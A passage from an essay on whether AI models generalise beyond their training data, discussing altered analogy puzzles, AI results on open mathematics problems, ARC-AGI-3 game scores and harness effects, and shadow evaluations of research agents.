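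Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators changed a different kind of puzzle, in which a solver sees "abc" become "abd" and has to change "ijk" in the same way, giving "ijl". They rearranged the alphabet, so the solver had to work out which letter comes next in the new order. The models they tested had trouble with this, although the rule was the same and the prompt included the new alphabet.

A better test would give the same changed problems to people and vary the type of change. Suppose a model solves 90% of the original puzzles, 85% after the objects get new but ordinary names, and 40% after a small change to the rules makes the well-known solutions fail. Suppose people given the same puzzles score 90%, 88% and 80%. With the new names, the model's score falls only 3 points more than people's, so wording is not the main problem. With the new rules, it falls 40 points more, which would be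 good evidence that the model had relied on known solutions. If the gap disappeared in the next model, critics would have to give up the claim for puzzles of this kind, and couldn't just widen what they count as covered by the training data.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics would be an even cleaner test if we could be sure that the training data didn't contain the answers, but in practice that is hard. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot reports that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and that Weil deleted his post. The problems were listed as open because the person who kept the list didn't know of the solutions.

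A group of mathematicians avoided this difficulty in February 2026 with a challenge called First Proof. They set ten problems from their own research that they had already solved, and kept the solutions secret until the challenge ended. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least two of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the competing models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten. The models also produced thousands of pages of garbage, in which they cited a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

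Nobody had published the eight solutions, so the models can't have copied them, though some may have been close to published ones. But Litt's count combines the successes of all the models, and experts had to find them among so many failures that a mathematician with the same record would soon lose their readers.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a result on a much better-known problem. If one places n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The four corners of a unit square have four such pairs, one for each side. Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and conjectured that for large n the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n itself, with an exponent that approaches 1. The model found arrangements with at least

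$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs for a fixed δ above zero, which disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, reports. That is a tiny improvement for any realistic number of points, since a million to the power of 0.014 is only about 1.2, but the factor grows without limit. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, Litt and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, signed a paper discussing the proof, and Gowers called it a milestone.

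Was this interpolation? A reader's comment on the newsletter vzocca quotes one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had been working with number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions, for example by including √2. He had thought of using more and more complicated ones, but found the idea scary because it often doesn't work out. According to the commenter, this was exactly the approach that succeeded. The model therefore combined things experts already knew, in a way that one expert had already considered.

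This supports Howard's description but makes it much less of a criticism. A few months earlier, he had said that models were solving Erdős problems by putting together "very closely related things" that people had already figured out. If the unit distance proof is an example, mathematicians had missed such a combination for nearly 80 years. The model may also have had an advantage because a company can let it pursue many approaches that usually fail at little cost, while a person with other things to do may sensibly abandon them.

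In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, this time from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists high-dimensional geometry, group theory and cryptography among the areas the problems came from. OpenAI wrote that none of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

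A Lean check protects very well against the hidden mistakes that Litt complained about. It shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. It also can't show that a proof is new or credit the people whose ideas the proof uses. Noze noted that other AI agents had reviewed the results but that peer review had not begun. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to OpenAI's approach.

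Willison (2026) also noticed that OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent money on without success. The model solved half the problems if it tried 20, but only 1% if it tried 1,000, which would have cost at most $2 million at the same price per problem. Either way, it can sometimes solve problems that people have failed to solve for a decade. But a 1% success rate would fit Ruthenis's picture of isolated points of competence rather well, while a 50% rate would be hard to reconcile with it.

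Lattner makes a different distinction, between applying known abstractions and inventing new ones. Programs and proofs have clear criteria of success, and models can keep trying until they meet them, but he writes that there is "no test suite for an idea that does not exist". Mathematicians also do more than solve problems. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted in The Washington Post (2026), expects them to spend more of their time creating techniques and definitions and judging which ideas are deep. In 1800 nobody could have asked for the concept of a group, which mathematicians now use to describe symmetry, because nobody knew it was missing, and its value took decades to become clear. If a model proposed such a concept today, a proof checker could confirm that the definition was well formed, but mathematicians would have to use it for some time before they could tell whether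 it was any good.

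## Tests in which the system is not told the goal

Most tests tell an AI system what to do: a mathematics problem states the question, and a programming test describes the program. But an examiner can also leave out the goal, so that the system has to work out what counts as success before pursuing it. A system that can do this in one new situation after another doesn't need an instruction or a training signal for each task. A collection of narrow skills should fail such a test, unless one of the skills is working out what a new situation requires. The examiner still uses a scoring rule as the evaluation criterion, but the system doesn't know it.

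The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The whole series is based on his measure of intelligence, skill relative to practice. In the two earlier versions, the solver saw a few example pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid into the other, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no examples.

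### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about the test, describes a screen of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player learn how the game works, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

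Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and don't use conventions such as green meaning "go". The player can rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early in life, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

A language model receives the screen as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." After each move it gets the new screen and the number of the current level. It never sees its score, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out.

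Reaching a new level therefore works as a reward. Legg and Hutter's agents also have to discover their goal from rewards, but they may receive one at every step, whereas here the player gets the first reward only after winning a level. Until then, the player has to guess the goal from how the game looks and what the keys do. Luck is little help after the first level, because ARC Prize wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

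The paper calls this skill "goal-setting" and links it to the player's own drive, but "goal-finding" would be more accurate. A player who ignored the puzzle and used the keys to draw a pretty pattern would be setting a goal but would score zero, like the mathematician who ignores the tester's rewards.

### Paint and a picture in the corner

In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint, and a small picture in the top left corner. A player who tries the keys finds that one turns the container and another applies paint. The player then has to guess that the picture is a target and that turning the container changes where the paint goes. To solve the level, the player turns the container the right way before each use of the paint until the result matches the picture, and the level ends if the guess was right.

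ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed at this. Claude Opus 4.7 found the turning by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan for copying the picture. GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as one about falling sand, or as Flood-It, a colour puzzle. ARC Prize examined 160 replays, using AI tools for the first reading and people to check the findings. The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to win.

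Winning a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. That level happened to be forgiving, but the next one required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A single success is compatible with many theories about the rules and the goal, so a player has to keep testing its theory after winning.

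The next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it worked out by the fifth screen of the game ar25 that two objects moved as mirror images of each other, but then pursued a wrong sub-goal.

### Why moves count

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical person completes a level in h moves and the AI system takes a moves, the system's score for that level is

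$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the person. A system that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times as many moves as the person, so a completed level is worth at least 4%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five times, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the person on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third, which earns it 0.25 for that level, and gets stuck on the fourth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%, although it completed three levels out of five.

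Counting only completed levels would reward programs that try everything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the screens it has reached and explores systematically from there. Without any training, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the language models of the time. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, learned to predict which actions would change the screen. This is close to an internal drive to have an effect, such as empowerment. Such a drive can get a program through some levels before it has identified the goal, but it takes many moves.

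### How people did

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. All ten were playing the game for the first time, and ARC Prize dropped any game that didn't meet this standard. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people in 90-minute sessions, and half of their attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Participants received a fee for the session and five dollars for each game they solved.

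The average person's score is less certain. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure, but its estimate fits the selection rule better, since a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people failed to finish it.

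### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

These are the highest scores at several points in 2026, on 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
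| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure results from a change in the scoring. At the release, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of the ten people. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, in The Decoder, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. By April, ARC Prize was instead using the median of the people who completed a level, which put Opus first, so the order of models below 1% doesn't mean much.

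The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Because time was short, ARC Prize tested the model only at its "high" reasoning effort setting, not the maximum. Both September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They are for the same model on the same games, and the main difference is the harness.

### What the harness remembers

In these games, the harness (the software around the model) shows the model the screen, sends the model's move to the game, and determines what earlier information the model can still see when it makes its next move.

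ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two versions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from move to move and condenses long conversations. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, it found that the harness discarded all the model's private reasoning after each move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to make sense of the game again at every turn. When its reasoning was kept and old material was summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

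For Astra, the memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", while with the Standard harness it reached only 62.7% at maximum effort. Oddly, with the Standard harness Astra scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

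The harness also affects which comparisons are fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That makes sense for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved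 a game. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

### Better reasoning, practice or software

The rise could have come from the models getting better at exploring and working out goals in general, from their practice on similar games, or from the software around the models.

Software can raise a model's scores. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness for Opus 4.6 using a few public games. On a version of one game, the model scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% either way. In such cases, people have found a strategy that suits some games and built it into the program. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies memory but no strategy.

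Software also doesn't explain why newer models beat older ones in the same harness. With the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7%. The difference is also large among models with better memory. GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on the public games, while Astra got 99.9% on the unpublished ones, which ARC Prize designed to be harder. Most of the improvement must come from the models themselves, through better reasoning, practice or both.

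AI systems may well do better on these tests because they have practised on similar games. Puzzle games meet both of Patel's conditions for successful training, because a program can check whether a player has won and a thousand copies of a model can play the same level. ARC Prize suspects that models had already trained on puzzles like those in its older tests. Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that green was number 3 and magenta number 6. ARC Prize uses that code, but the prompt didn't include it, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles.

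ARC Prize tried to prevent this by keeping most of the new games private and making them unlike the public ones. It also treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would fail this test if a single 200-line program could solve both. Thane Ruthenis's map of problems lacks this kind of measure. But the test compares the games with one another, and only a model's developers know how close they are to the games in its training.

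The best evidence for practice concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less in these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common elements, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than discovered the rules by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. But ARC Prize credits the model's record to stronger logical reasoning.

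These explanations are compatible. Someone who has played a hundred puzzle games will be better at the next one, and the people in ARC Prize's tests had presumably played some too. Zeng and colleagues found that models that had practised more kinds of exercises did better on unfamiliar ones. If Astra practised on thousands of games, it may have acquired a real ability to work out what a new game requires, but that ability may not extend beyond games.

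A small test by Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, suggests that much of the difficulty in games of this kind lies in figuring out how they work. A small model scored 37 when it started from nothing, and 96 when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. The result is the vendor's own, but it fits ARC Prize's remark about models that understand a game.

Astra's replays show it working out each game as it played. It described each game in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves it planned. In another harness, which let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for fights and moving guards as it met them, and compared its predictions with what happened. This looks much more like learning a new game than looking up a stored answer. However, practice on other games could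 have taught it to take notes and build models this way.

Tests less similar to a model's training data would help. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game's details were new to the model, but it is the sequel to a well-known game and players are told what they have to do, so it tests learning rules more than finding a goal.

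ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal that somebody designed. The result still counts against one version of the collection-of-skills view. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that AI reasoning remains tied to knowledge of a subject and to training for specific tasks. If that is still true, playing puzzle games with unknown rules and goals now has to count as a single task, and a skill that broad is hard to call narrow.

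### Research questions without a known answer

A player of ARC-AGI-3 finds out when it has won a level, but an agent doing research often gets no such signal. For example, an agent asked why a training method works on large models and fails on small ones may run fifty experiments without error, none of which distinguishes between the possible explanations. To notice this, it has to judge for itself what would count as an answer.

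*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a way to test this, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. The agent can't have read the answer, and the graders know the problem better than anyone. The usual alternatives are tests with checkable answers, which leave out open-ended research, and anonymous peer review, which is overloaded and unreliable.

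In July, the researchers reported on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on their own answer may undervalue a different one. The study also came out before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how Astra would do. If Astra failed in the same way, its success at the games would look like a skill at puzzles with a definite solution. If it succeeded, practice on games would be a much weaker explanation for that success.

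ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. A scoring formula like the one for the games is unlikely to work for this, as Lattner's remark about test suites suggests. People would probably have to judge the results afterwards, as they did in the two papers.
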